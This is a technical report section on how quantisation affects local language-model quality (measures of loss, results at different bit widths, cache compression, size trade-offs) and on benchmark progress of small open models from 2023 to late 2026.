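Mixed-precision files use more bits where errors do the most harm. Llama.cpp's K-quants group weights into super-blocks of 256, divide these into smaller groups, and often quantise the groups' scales as well. The suffixes S, M and L stand for small, medium and large. In its dynamic files, Unsloth chooses a format for each layer separately, and the choices differ from model to model.

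A developer can also reduce the loss from rounding through quantisation-aware training (QAT). The model makes its predictions with rounded weights while the training algorithm adjusts the full-precision weights behind them, so the final weights work better after rounding. Google released QAT versions of its Gemma 3 models in 2025. In Unsloth's tests on MMLU, the older multiple-choice exam, the 4-bit QAT version of the 12-billion-parameter model scored 67.07% and the BF16 original 67.15%. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the scores were 70.6% and 71.5%. But Unsloth's own 4-bit file of the ordinary 27-billion-parameter model also scored 71.5% and was slightly smaller than the QAT version. Unsloth has an interest in that comparison, but QAT plausibly adds little at 4 bits, because careful rounding already loses little quality.

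Some developers now release their models in 4-bit form. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, from August 2025, store most of their weights in MXFP4, a format in which each weight is a 4-bit floating-point number and every 32 weights share an 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. Moonshot AI applied 4-bit rounding while training Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters, and released it in that form in November 2025. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF*, a page of further compressed copies, treats a 4-bit file as the "full quality" baseline. An owner who runs such a model at 4 bits loses no quality, because there is no better version, but also can't shrink it fourfold, as they could a 16-bit model.

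### What the measures of loss miss

The traditional measure is perplexity. The tester runs an ordinary text through the model, takes the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, and calculates

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p).

A perplexity of 7 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Kurt measured 7.32 for Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, 7.56 for the Q4_K_M version and 8.96 for Q3_K_S, the smallest 3-bit version. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, but it depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If quantisation makes some of these probabilities too high and others too low, the errors can cancel out.

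KL divergence compares the two models' whole predictions. If the original gives token i the probability pᵢ and the quantised model gives it qᵢ, the divergence at that position is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

and the tester averages it over many positions. It is zero only when the predictions are identical, so errors can't cancel. But the number doesn't show whether the changes matter. In Unsloth's tests of Gemma 3 27B, the divergence was 0.02 for a 4-bit file, 0.22 for a 2-bit file and 0.80 for a file of between 1 and 2 bits. The first step, a ninefold increase, cost less than 3 points on MMLU (71.5% to 68.7%), while the second, less than a fourfold increase, cost more than 20 (68.7% to 48.1%). The result also depends on the sample text. Unsloth warns that files calibrated on Wikipedia look better than they should when testers measure them on Wikipedia.

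Task accuracy is the measure closest to what an owner cares about, but it is noisy and can hide changes. Kurt's 5-bit Q5_0 file averaged 69.9 on five tests, against 69.5 for the 16-bit original, a difference more likely to be chance than improvement. If quantisation makes six right answers wrong and six wrong answers right on a test of a hundred questions, accuracy stays the same although twelve answers have changed. *Accuracy Is Not All You Need*, a paper cited by Unsloth, recommends counting these "flips" and finds that they correlate closely with KL divergence. Counting flips shows how much the copy differs from the original, but not whether it is worse, and works best on tests with short, fixed answers.

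All of these measures can miss errors that build up as a model writes. In a perplexity or KL test, both models are given the same text at every position, so a bad choice at one token doesn't affect the next. Unsloth also has the original and the copy each write 32 tokens, and counts how often all 32 match. One very small copy of Qwen3.8-27B chose the same next token as the original about 77% of the time, but matched all 32 tokens in only about 8% of cases.

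### Losses at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

Three studies from 2026 give most of the figures in the table below. Kurt (2026) compares llama.cpp formats on five short tests of arithmetic, common sense, instruction-following, knowledge and truthfulness. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning models on six sets of mathematics, science, logic and programming problems. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) presents a new quantisation method and tests it on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software-engineering tasks in which a model works as an agent, reading files, running commands and changing code. For rival methods, Kim quotes results that Unsloth obtained with different agent software, so the full-precision model has two scores.

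| Bits per weight | Model and method | Test | Full precision | Quantised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | Llama 3.1 8B, Q8_0 | Mean of five short tests | 69.5 | 69.4 | Kurt |
| 4.9 | Llama 3.1 8B, Q4_K_M | Same | 69.5 | 69.2 | Kurt |
| 3.6 | Llama 3.1 8B, Q3_K_S | Same | 69.5 | 65.5 | Kurt |
| 4 (nominal) | Qwen3-4B, GPTQ | Mean of six reasoning tests | 72.5 | 71.6 | Lian and colleagues |
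| 3 (nominal) | Qwen3-4B, GPTQ | Same | 72.5 | 67.1 | Lian and colleagues |
| 3 (nominal) | Qwen3-4B, AWQ | Same | 72.5 | 45.7 | Lian and colleagues |
| 3 (nominal) | Qwen3-30B, GPTQ | Same | 74.8 | 74.7 | Lian and colleagues |
| 3 (nominal) | Qwen3-30B, AWQ | Same | 74.8 | 68.4 | Lian and colleagues |
| 4.2 | Qwen3.8-27B, Unsloth | DeepSWE tasks solved | 45.7 | 41.0 | Kim |
| 3.0 | Qwen3.8-27B, GSQ-RCO | Same | 45.7 | 29.0 | Kim |
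| 3.0 | Qwen3.8-27B, NariQ | Same | 44 | 47 | Kim |
| 2.5 | Qwen3.8-27B, Unsloth | Same | 45.7 | 24.5 | Kim |
| 2.5 | Qwen3.8-27B, NariQ | Same | 44 | 46 | Kim |
| 2.0 | Qwen3.8-27B, NariQ | Same | 44 | 33 | Kim |

At 8 bits the loss is too small to measure, and at 4 bits it is about a point or less on the first two groups of tests. At 3 bits the method matters more than the number of bits. The small Qwen3 model lost 27 points with AWQ and 5 with GPTQ. Larger models lose less. With Malandrino's method at 2.7 bits per parameter, the Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters lost 9.6, 4.6 and 3.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

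A model can do worse at 8 bits than at 4 if the 8-bit scheme suits it badly. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 95.3% to 92.1% at 4 bits but to 65.1% at 8 bits, and that another 70-billion-parameter model fell to 11.2% at 8 bits. Kurt's model lost almost no quality when its weights were rounded to 8 bits, so the fault probably lies in that particular 8-bit scheme or its software.

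### Long answers, long inputs and agents

Tests with short answers understate the quality lost on demanding work. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found 4-bit weights nearly lossless for reasoning models when the method was well chosen. Losses were larger on harder problems and in models trained to reason with reinforcement learning.

A quantised model may still reach the right answer but take longer. Lian and colleagues found that GPTQ at 4 bits lengthened the reasoning by 12% in Qwen3-4B and by 4% in Qwen3-30B. At 3 bits the increases were 49% and 19%, and with AWQ at 3 bits Qwen3-4B wrote nearly four times as much as the unquantised model. The extra text often repeated earlier steps. On a local machine, reading 3 bits per weight instead of 4 makes generating each token at most a third faster, so a much longer answer takes more time overall. At 2 bits, *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in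 Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models got stuck in loops and used up their token allowance before answering. The problem was mild in Qwen3-32B and severe in Qwen3-8B.

Long inputs have a similar effect. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) tested several models on tasks with inputs of more than 64,000 tokens and on tasks that require long answers. Average losses were 0.2 and 0.8 points for two 8-bit methods and 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points for three 4-bit methods. Losses grew with input length on tasks that involved finding information in the input.

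Agents combine long inputs with long outputs. A DeepSWE task takes about 150 tool calls on average, and the median context is 92,000 tokens. The 3-bit GSQ-RCO version of Qwen3.8-27B scores 96.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 97.7% for the original, but it solves only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. An extra risk of about 1 in 325 that any given tool call contains a fatal mistake would be enough to explain the drop. AIME is also nearly too easy for this model, so a weakened copy can still do well on it.

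Kim attributes the gap to calibration. Many methods calibrate on short pieces of web text and count every token equally, but an agent's success depends on the tokens it writes, and most of its context may be files and command output. NariQ calibrates on recordings of the full-precision model working as an agent and counts only errors in predicting the model's own tokens. It estimates how much each part of the model contributes to those errors and gives more bits to the parts that contribute most. In the output layer, it gives more bits to tokens the model is likely to use. At 3.0 and 2.5 bits, the quantised models did as well as the original on DeepSWE and on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

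One trial per DeepSWE task is too few to rule out a loss. The 3-bit file's average share of new tests passed was 1.9 points higher than the original's, but the standard error was 3.2 points, so a true loss of 4 points is still possible. Kim did not run the rival files with the same agent software, but their losses at 3 bits and below are so large that different software is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Calibrating on too narrow a range of text can also reduce quality. Kim tuned the scales of an earlier 2-bit NariQ file only on coding sessions, and it scored 77.3% on AIME. Adding general text raised the score to 86.0%.

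*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) found no significant loss at 4 bits in four older and weaker coding agents. Each model attempted 115 programming-competition problems three times, with a tool for running its code. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which solved about 16 problems per run at full precision and 12 with AWQ. The models solved so few problems that the study could easily have missed a loss that matters in practice. It did find clear changes in behaviour. Over the three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 27 problems at full precision and 25 with AWQ. The full-precision version solved 17 of its 27 without running any code, while the quantised version solved none that way. An owner who used the model without the tool would have noticed a much larger loss than the totals show.

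### Quantising the cache

The software can also quantise the KV cache. For Qwen3 32B with a 20,000-token context, reducing the cache from 8 to 4 bits per value would free 1.2 GiB, enough for about 2 billion more parameters at 4.9 bits each.

*MixKVQ* (2025) explains that cache errors can accumulate from layer to layer and from token to token. Quantisation usually damages keys more than values because some key channels contain outliers. In tests on two 8-billion-parameter models, *Kitty* (2025) reports almost no loss with a 4-bit cache but average drops of 15 and 10 points with an ordinary 2-bit cache. *KVarN* (2026) traces much of the damage to badly scaled tokens and gets a nearly lossless cache at 2.3 bits by correcting the scaling. Small models may lose more quality even at 4 bits. *PAIR* (2026) found that a 4-bit cache barely affected a 32-billion-parameter model but made a 7-billion-parameter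 model produce garbage on the same question-answering test.

Hybrid models have an additional weak point, the fixed-size memory of their DeltaNet layers, called the state. The model rewrites the state at every token, so rounding errors carry over into every later version. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) found that a 4-bit cache did no harm to such a model, which solved about 60% of a sample of GSM8K problems. Storing the state in 8 bits cut this to 35%, although perplexity rose by only 0.4%. Carrying each rounding error forward and correcting for it later made even a 6-bit state nearly harmless. The state takes little memory, so owners can also avoid the problem by leaving it at 16 bits.

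### A larger model at fewer bits, or a smaller one at more?

Suppose a machine has 16 GB of memory, of which 3 GB goes to the cache and overhead. The remaining 13 GB can hold these models.

| Average bits per weight | Largest model that fits |
|---|---|
| 16 | 6.5 billion parameters |
| 8.5 | 12 billion |
| 4.9 | 21 billion |
| 3.6 | 29 billion |
| 2.5 | 42 billion |

In their classic work on k-bit scaling laws, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2023) compared models of many sizes at the same total number of bits and found that 4 bits per weight was almost always the best choice. Their models answered directly, without long reasoning.

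*Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025; a different Kim) repeated the comparison with Qwen3 reasoning models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, counting the cache as well as the weights. On GPQA Diamond, the science exam, 4 bits was again the best choice at most memory sizes, but on AIME higher precision was better. There, the 8-billion model at 8 bits (8.9 GB of weights) consistently beat the 14-billion model at 4 bits (9.3 GB). The study suggests that knowledge depends on the number of parameters, while calculation depends on their precision.

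The AIME result may be partly due to the quantisation method, because Kim and colleagues used only GPTQ. Lian and colleagues tried five 4-bit methods on Qwen3-4B, and the quantised versions scored between 50% and 80% on AIME, against 76.7% for the original. Each version was run only once on 30 questions, so much of that spread is chance, but plain rounding was clearly worse than careful methods. In the 2026 results for Qwen3.8-27B, two 3-bit versions stayed within a point of the original on AIME, which also weakens the case for 8 bits.

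Very low precision can cancel the advantage of a larger model. In Unsloth's figures for Gemma 3, the 12-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes 7.5 GB and scores 67.1% on MMLU, while the 27-billion-parameter model quantised to 7.3 GB scores 59.2%. With 10 GB available, the larger model scores 68.7%, more than the smaller one does at any precision. With just under 13 GB, as in the example above, it scores 70.9% at about 3 bits. For this pair, the larger model becomes the better choice somewhere between 9 and 10 GB.

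The point at which a smaller model at higher precision becomes the better choice shifts as methods improve. Malandrino's 2.7-bit version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores 75.7% on MMLU, compared with 73.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model in 4-bit AWQ, which needs at least as much memory. The two were too close to separate on GSM8K. Low precision is still a poor choice for the smallest models. *ThinkBit* (2026) reports one of the best 2-bit results for Qwen3-1.7B, 73.0% on a set of mathematics problems. The smallest 2-bit file already published scored 1.0% on the same problems, but the smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 76.0% at 8 bits. Among much larger models, Unsloth reports that a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in a nominally 1-bit format solves 65.8% of DeepSWE tasks, while Qwen3.8-27B at full precision solves about 40%. Even at that precision, a model with around 750 billion parameters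 needs well over 100 GB.

For 16 GB of memory in late 2026, the evidence favours a model of about 27 billion parameters at 3 to 4 bits. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B* recommends 17 to 19 GB for the 4-bit version, which is too much for this limit. Unsloth's 3.8-bit file takes up about 13 GB and solved 93% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original model, and the 3-bit NariQ file takes up 10.1 GB. With either file, an agent's long context may not fit in the remaining memory, so Kim plans to quantise the cache. Kim did not test a smaller model of the same generation at 8 bits, which would be the most direct comparison.

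### Do heavily trained models compress badly?

Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to, and two papers from 2024 warned that this would make quantisation more harmful. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), by Kumar and colleagues, fitted a formula to the extra prediction error that a model makes after quantisation:

extra error = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c).

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits after quantisation. The other letters are positive constants. The extra error grows with more training data and shrinks with more parameters or more bits. The proposed explanation is that longer training stores more information in each weight, so rounding destroys more. The formula implies that, at low precision, training on more data past some point makes the quantised model worse. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained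 LLMs* (2024) found similarly that the extra error grows in proportion to D^0.53, so ten times as much data would more than triple it.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute the cause. They tracked six families of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, through training on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the error from quantisation hardly changed over trillions of tokens while the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, stayed constant. The error jumped when the developer lowered the learning rate at the end, as developers normally do to get the best final model. They then trained 160-million-parameter models on between 10 and 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate in the same way each time, and all the models ended up with a similar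 quantisation error. The earlier studies had let the learning-rate schedule vary along with the amount of data, so they could not separate the two effects.

The models in the controlled experiments were tiny, and the error of an even smaller one grew slowly with more data, so the amount of data may have some effect. But at 4 bits, training on more data has not caused the severe losses some feared. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 2,000 per parameter, and Kurt's Q4_K_M version lost only 0.3 points. Developers can also reduce the problem. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that averaging the weights of several training runs made models easier to quantise, and *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that the error grows more slowly with data when rounding is part of training.

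### How much more quantisation can add

Going from 16 to 4 bits per parameter quadruples the number of parameters that fit in a given amount of memory. A typical 4-bit file actually uses about 4.9 bits per parameter, which reduces the gain to a factor of about 3.3. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) found about the same factor for a newer model, whose memory use fell from 17.5 GB to 5.4 GB. The GPTQ quantisation method dates from 2022, and people were already running 4-bit models on home computers in 2023, so most of this gain came before the period over which the progress of local models is usually measured, or at its very start.

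Going from 4 to 2 bits can at most double the number of parameters again, and the loss in quality offsets part of the benefit. Malandrino's MMLU figures for Qwen3 allow a rough estimate of the net gain. In 4-bit AWQ, moving from the 4-billion to the 8-billion model adds 5.7 points. Compressing the larger model to 2.7 bits, so that it takes up about as much memory as the smaller one, loses 4.2 of those points. Moving from 8 to 14 billion adds 4.3 points, and compression loses 2.5. The net gain is between one and two points in each case.

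Better codes can't reduce the error much further. Kim notes that, for weights that follow a bell curve, the best current 2-bit codes have a mean squared error of 0.069, while the theoretical minimum is 0.063. Since one extra bit cuts the squared error to a quarter, even a perfect code would save only about 0.07 bits per weight. Most further gains will have to come from deciding which errors matter, as NariQ does, or from more training. *ParetoQ* (2025) found that, with such training, models at 2 bits, 3 bits and even three possible values per weight often did better than 4-bit models of the same file size. *Right On Q* (2026) trained quantised models on text those models had generated, and its 2-bit Qwen3-4B did better on average than 2-bit versions of the 8-billion-parameter model made with any rival method it tested.

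These improvements can raise B, the best score on a fixed machine, without a new model being released. Qwen3.8-27B was already available in August 2026. In the autumn, an owner with room for about 10 GB of weights could run an Unsloth file that solved 72% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. In November, the same owner could switch to an 8.4 GB NariQ file that solved about as many as the original, if the remaining memory could hold the context. The NariQ file needs Kim's modified version of llama.cpp, which is tuned for Nvidia's newest cards and runs more slowly on others.

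## How much has the best local model improved since 2023?

New models have raised B, the best score on a fixed machine, far more than better compression has. In late 2023, the first scored model small enough for a 24 GB graphics card did no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science exam. The best model of that size scored about 70% in the summer of 2025 and 89% in August 2026, which left little room for the exam to show further progress. On DeepSWE, the set of software-engineering tasks, the leading models of this size scored 13% in April 2026 and 62% in December.

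### The staircase to August 2025

Epoch AI's study of consumer graphics cards lists 42 small open-weight models. Epoch found candidates on two public rankings, the OpenLLM Leaderboard and Artificial Analysis, and used only Artificial Analysis after the OpenLLM Leaderboard closed in February 2025. It took each score from Artificial Analysis if possible, then from Epoch's own measurements, and then from the developer, whose scores tend to be slightly higher.

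The table below lists the models that set a new GPQA Diamond record among those with up to 40 billion parameters. The memory column gives the estimated size of the weights at 4.9 bits each, the average for a common 4-bit format. "Reasoning" marks models trained to write out long intermediate steps before answering.

| Date | Model (developer) | Parameters | Memory | Reasoning | Best score, 40-billion cap | Best score, 28-billion cap |
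|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 7 billion | 4 GB | no | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Apr 2024 | Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 8 billion | 5 GB | no | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Apr 2024 | Phi-3 Medium (Microsoft) | 14 billion | 9 GB | no | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| Jun 2024 | Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 27 billion | 17 GB | no | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Sep 2024 | Qwen2.5 32B (Alibaba) | 33 billion | 20 GB | no | 47.0% | 38.0% |
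| Nov 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 33 billion | 20 GB | yes | 56.0% | 38.0% |
| Dec 2024 | Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 15 billion | 9 GB | no | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B (DeepSeek) | 33 billion | 20 GB | yes | 62.0% | 57.5% |
| Feb 2025 | s1.1-32B (Stanford and others) | 33 billion | 20 GB | yes | 63.6% | 57.5% |
| Mar 2025 | EXAONE Deep 32B (LG) | 32 billion | 20 GB | yes | 66.1% | 62.6% |
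| Apr 2025 | Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 33 billion | 20 GB | yes | 66.8% | 62.6% |
| Apr 2025 | Phi-4 Reasoning Plus (Microsoft) | 15 billion | 9 GB | yes | 68.9% | 68.9% |
| Jul 2025 | EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG) | 32 billion | 20 GB | yes | 74.0% | 68.9% |

The last column includes scores from two smaller models not named in the table. Mistral Small 2 scored 38% in September 2024, and the 7.8-billion-parameter EXAONE Deep scored 62.6% in March 2025.

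### Holding the size cap fixed

Epoch AI's own series rises 56 points, from 18% to 74%, but it switches from the lower cap to the higher one when the RTX 5090 arrives. With the 28-billion cap throughout, the rise is 50.9 points, so about a tenth of the apparent progress comes from the change of card.

The gap between the two caps was sometimes much larger and sometimes zero. It opened in September 2024, when Alibaba released Qwen2.5 32B, and was 18 points for two weeks in late November and early December. It closed when Microsoft released Phi-4, a model with 15 billion parameters that led under both caps. The gap later reopened, and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus closed it again in April 2025. From mid-September 2024 to early August 2025, the daily gap averaged 4.5 points.

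No model in the table has more than 33 billion parameters, about the most that fits on a 24 GB card with a 20,000-token context. The 40-billion column is therefore also a fair record of progress for someone who has kept a 24 GB card such as the RTX 3090 or RTX 4090. The 28-billion column suits someone who wants more room for long texts.

The other three measures in Epoch AI's data rose as well.

| Measure | First scored model, 2023 | Best by August 2025, 28-billion cap | Best by August 2025, 40-billion cap |
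|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 18% (Mistral 7B) | 68.9% (Phi-4 Reasoning Plus) | 74% (EXAONE 4.0 32B) |
| MMLU-Pro | 25% (Mistral 7B) | 77% (Qwen3 14B) | 82% (EXAONE 4.0 32B) |
| AA Index, 2025 version | 2 (Qwen-14B) | 49 (gpt-oss-20B) | 53 (Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507) |
| Chatbot Arena Elo | 1,145 (Vicuna-13B) | 1,363 (Gemma 3 27B) | 1,382 (Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507) |

Under the lower cap, a different developer holds each of the four records, so the best model depends on the test as well as the machine.

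The updated Qwen3 30B-A3B, from July 2025, scores 237 Elo points higher than Vicuna-13B, from August 2023, so visitors to the site should prefer the newer model's answer about 80% of the time. Epoch AI's fitted trend is 125 points a year, which implies that the best local model should win 67% of votes against the best one from a year earlier.

### How reliable the steps are

The staircase is least reliable at its beginning, where two problems make progress look faster than it was. First, Mistral 7B's score of 18% is below the 25% expected from guessing, and measuring the improvement from 25% instead makes it seven points smaller. Second, the table has no model above 14 billion parameters before June 2024. Larger models existed, including the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA from 2023, and some may have scored higher than Mistral 7B.

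Small increases in B may be due to chance. A score near 65% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points, and five of the twelve increases under the 40-billion cap are 2.5 points or less. Because B is a maximum, a score that is high by chance stays in the record until another model beats it. This biases B upward, although models missing from the data bias it downward.

Mixing sources also adds some error. The table lists Artificial Analysis' scores as whole numbers, so a score like Phi-4 Reasoning Plus's 68.9% probably came from another source, perhaps Microsoft. If only the whole-number scores were used, the best model under the 28-billion cap in August 2025 would be Mistral's Magistral Small, at 64%. The best under the 40-billion cap would still be EXAONE 4.0, and the gap between the caps would double to ten points.

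These errors don't change the main result, because the gain of 40 to 50 points is far larger than any of them and all four measures show improvement. How much of the gain carries over to everyday use is less certain, since Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

### From 2025 to 2026

Epoch AI's table ends in August 2025. Most published scores for later models come from model cards, the pages where developers describe their releases, and these scores don't always match those from independent testers.

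Two models allow a check, because both Epoch AI and Qwen list them.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI | GPQA Diamond, Qwen | MMLU-Pro, Epoch AI | MMLU-Pro, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 62% | 71.5% | 74% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 | 71% | 73.4% | 81% | 80.9% |

The GPQA Diamond score for gpt-oss-20B is 9.5 points higher in one source than in the other. The testers may have set the model to different levels of reasoning effort. Its MMLU-Pro scores agree to within a point, so MMLU-Pro is the safer benchmark for comparing results across the two years.

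In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 85.5% on GPQA Diamond and 86.1% on MMLU-Pro, according to Qwen. Those scores are 11.5 and 4.1 points higher than EXAONE 4.0's, but the two models' figures come from different sources. By Qwen's own figures, Qwen3.5-27B scored 12.1 points higher on GPQA Diamond than Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, released seven months earlier. Some of that gain probably came earlier, from models released in the autumn and winter.

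### The releases of 2026

The next table includes SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks from real software projects. The memory figures are estimates at 4.9 bits per weight, except those for the last two models, which come from the developer or from Unsloth.

| Date | Model | Parameters | Memory at about 4 bits | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 17 GB | 85.5% | 51.2% | – |
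| By Apr 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 19 GB | 84.3% | 35.7% | – |
| Apr 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 17 GB | 87.8% | 53.5% | 13.3% |
| By Aug 2026 | Muse Glimmer 30B | 30 billion | 18 GB | 83.5% | 51.2% | – |
| Aug 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 17 GB | 89.2% | 61.7% | 42.2% |
| Nov 2026 | Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 20 GB | – | – | 48.2% |
| Dec 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion, plus lookup table | 21–25 GB, plus lookup table | – | – | 61.8% |

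Gemma 4 31B, from Google, and Muse Glimmer 30B didn't set a record on any test in the table. Both sets of scores come from Qwen, which makes competing models, but each model still beat one of Qwen's on at least one test. Gemma 4 scored 42.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, against 41.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Muse Glimmer scored 77.0% on IFBench, a test of following instructions, against 69.1% for Qwen3.6-27B.

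Independent testing supports the August record. Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.8-27B a score of 52 on the version of its index then in use, the highest of 135 open models with 4 to 40 billion parameters. The median score was 9, so a typical small model falls far below B.

Inkling 2 Mini is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model from the American company Thinking Machines. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that 12 of its 24 layers run three times for every token. Repeating layers adds computation without making the file larger. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that extra passes improved reasoning in a research version of the model but didn't improve its recall of facts.

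Inkling 2 Mini's lead over Qwen3.8-27B on DeepSWE is uncertain at full precision. Qwen measured 42.2% for its model, but Kim got 44% and Unsloth got 45.7% with other agent software. The standard error of one run on 113 tasks is nearly five percentage points. Artificial Analysis gives both models a score of 20 on the current version of its index.

Inkling 2 Mini's lead is clearer on a 24 GB card, where Qwen3.8-27B must be compressed to fit. A 4.2-bit version of Qwen solved 41.0% of the tasks in Unsloth's test. Thinking Machines trained most of Inkling 2 Mini's weights in a 4-bit format and released them that way, so the owner runs the same model the company tested. The model is about 20 GB, so it should fit on the card with a few gigabytes left for the cache and overhead.

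Inkling's record lasted two weeks, until Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December. In Qwen's own comparison on twelve tests, reported by the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西 in *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), Qwen4 beat Inkling 2 Mini on eleven and tied on the other. It beat Qwen3.8-27B on ten, so an owner might still have a reason to keep the older model. Artificial Analysis also scored Qwen4 higher in its first results, putting it five index points above both models.

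The choice of size cap made no difference for most of 2026, because the record-holders had 26 or 27 billion parameters, but it matters again with Qwen4. The best DeepSWE score in December is 48.2% under a 28-billion cap and 61.8% under a 40-billion cap. Qwen4 fits under the 40-billion cap only if its lookup table and drafting module are left out of the parameter count.

### When GPQA Diamond stopped being useful

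Qwen3.8-27B answered only about three more GPQA Diamond questions correctly than Qwen3.6-27B, from four months earlier. It improved much more on other tests in Qwen's model card for Qwen3.8-27B.

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 87.8% | 89.2% | 1.4 | 11% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming contests) | 83.9% | 90.3% | 6.4 | 40% |
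| SWE-bench Pro (real software projects) | 53.5% | 61.7% | 8.2 | 18% |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 63.4% | 73.0% | 9.6 | 26% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 63.9% | 84.3% | 20.4 | 57% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (long software tasks) | 13.3% | 42.2% | 28.9 | 33% |

The last column adjusts for the ceiling, since a model that already scores 88% can gain at most 12 points. GPQA Diamond still shows the least progress after this adjustment, so the ceiling only partly explains its small gain. The rest is probably because Alibaba concentrated on coding and long tasks, which the model card lists as the main improvements. A staircase based only on GPQA Diamond would make it look as if progress nearly stopped after February 2026.

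Artificial Analysis' index, which still included GPQA Diamond in August, shows the same contrast. In the firm's *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B*, February's Qwen3.5 35B A3B scores 30 on the index and August's Qwen3.8 27B scores 52, but their GPQA Diamond scores are only five points apart, at 84.2% and 89.2%. After the firm revised the index, Qwen3.8 27B's score fell from 52 to 20, although the model had not changed.

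MMLU-Pro levelled off even earlier. Qwen reports 86.2% for Qwen3.6-27B, just 0.1 points above Qwen3.5-27B. No single test covers the whole period from 2023 to the end of 2026 well. GPQA Diamond is useful up to early 2026, SWE-bench Pro from February to August, and DeepSWE from April to December. Points gained on different tests can't be meaningfully added together, so progress has to be reported separately for each test.

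### The shape of the staircase

In Epoch AI's data, the best GPQA Diamond score under the 40-billion-parameter cap rose twelve times in 22 months, or six to seven times a year. Under the 28-billion cap it rose seven times, or about four times a year. Four increases of more than five points each account for two thirds of the total gain under the higher cap and more than four fifths under the lower one, so an owner who changed models about twice a year, at the right times, would have got most of the benefit.

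The table lists five steps in 2026, as of early December. Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 each raised the GPQA Diamond record, and then Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen4 raised the DeepSWE record. Qwen3.8-27B made the largest step, gaining 28.9 points on DeepSWE, although its gain on GPQA Diamond was small.

Reasoning models account for seven of the twelve steps before August 2025 and 25.5 of the 56 points. The first of these steps came in late November 2024. After that, Phi-4 was the only model without long reasoning to set a record, and its 57.5% was still the best score for such a model in Epoch AI's table in August 2025. The 25.5 points include any gains from the better base models on which the later reasoning models were built, as well as gains from reasoning training.

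Qwen3.8-27B, a recent model, loses half its score when reasoning is switched off, even though the file and the machine stay the same. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B* gives it 20 on the current index at the highest reasoning level, 16 at the lowest and 10 with none.

Getting the higher score takes a long time on a home computer. At the highest level, Qwen3.8-27B writes about 110,000 tokens per index task. A dense model of this size should write about 43 tokens a second on an RTX 3090, so writing the output for one task would take about 43 minutes. Inkling 2 Mini writes more, about 152,000 tokens per task, but should write each token faster because it reads far fewer weights.

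The record has passed between developers less and less often. The 13 entries in the table for 2023 to 2025 include three each from Microsoft and Alibaba, two from LG, and one each from Mistral, Meta, Google, DeepSeek and the group around Stanford University. DeepSeek and the Stanford group already built theirs by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. In 2026, Alibaba made four of the five record-holders.

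### A computer with 128 GB of memory

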